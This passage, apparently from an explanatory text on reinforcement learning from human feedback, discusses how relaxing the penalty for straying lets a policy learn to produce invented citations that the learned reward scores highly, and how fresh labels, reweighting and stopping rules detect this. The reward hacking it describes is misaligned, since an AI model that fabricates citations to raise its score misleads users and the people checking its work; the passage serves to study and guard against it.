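Those runs should start with a strong penalty for straying and relax it in stages, with fresh labels at each stage. In the citation example, 100 random answers at $\beta = 0.5$ would include at least one invented citation 73% of the time. Labelling the highest-scoring answers is a more efficient way to find invented citations. At $\beta = 1$, a batch of 1,000 answers would contain about four, all at the top when ranked by score. The developer still needs the random sample to estimate the average true reward, since the top answers aren't typical.

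Old labels can remain useful after the policy changes if the reward is refitted with more weight on comparisons between answers that the new policy is likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the usual error bound, which assumes that the answers don't shift, to rewards refitted in this way. In the example, an invented citation would count 228 times as much at $\beta = 0.2$ as it did originally, so the refit would depend on a few labels. If the original data contained no invented citations, reweighting would not help and new labels would be needed.

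The developer should stop relaxing the penalty when the learned reward keeps rising but the labelled reward doesn't. In the table, this happens between $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The labeller has to look up the citations, because someone who judged the answers by how they read might well give a 2 to those with invented citations too.
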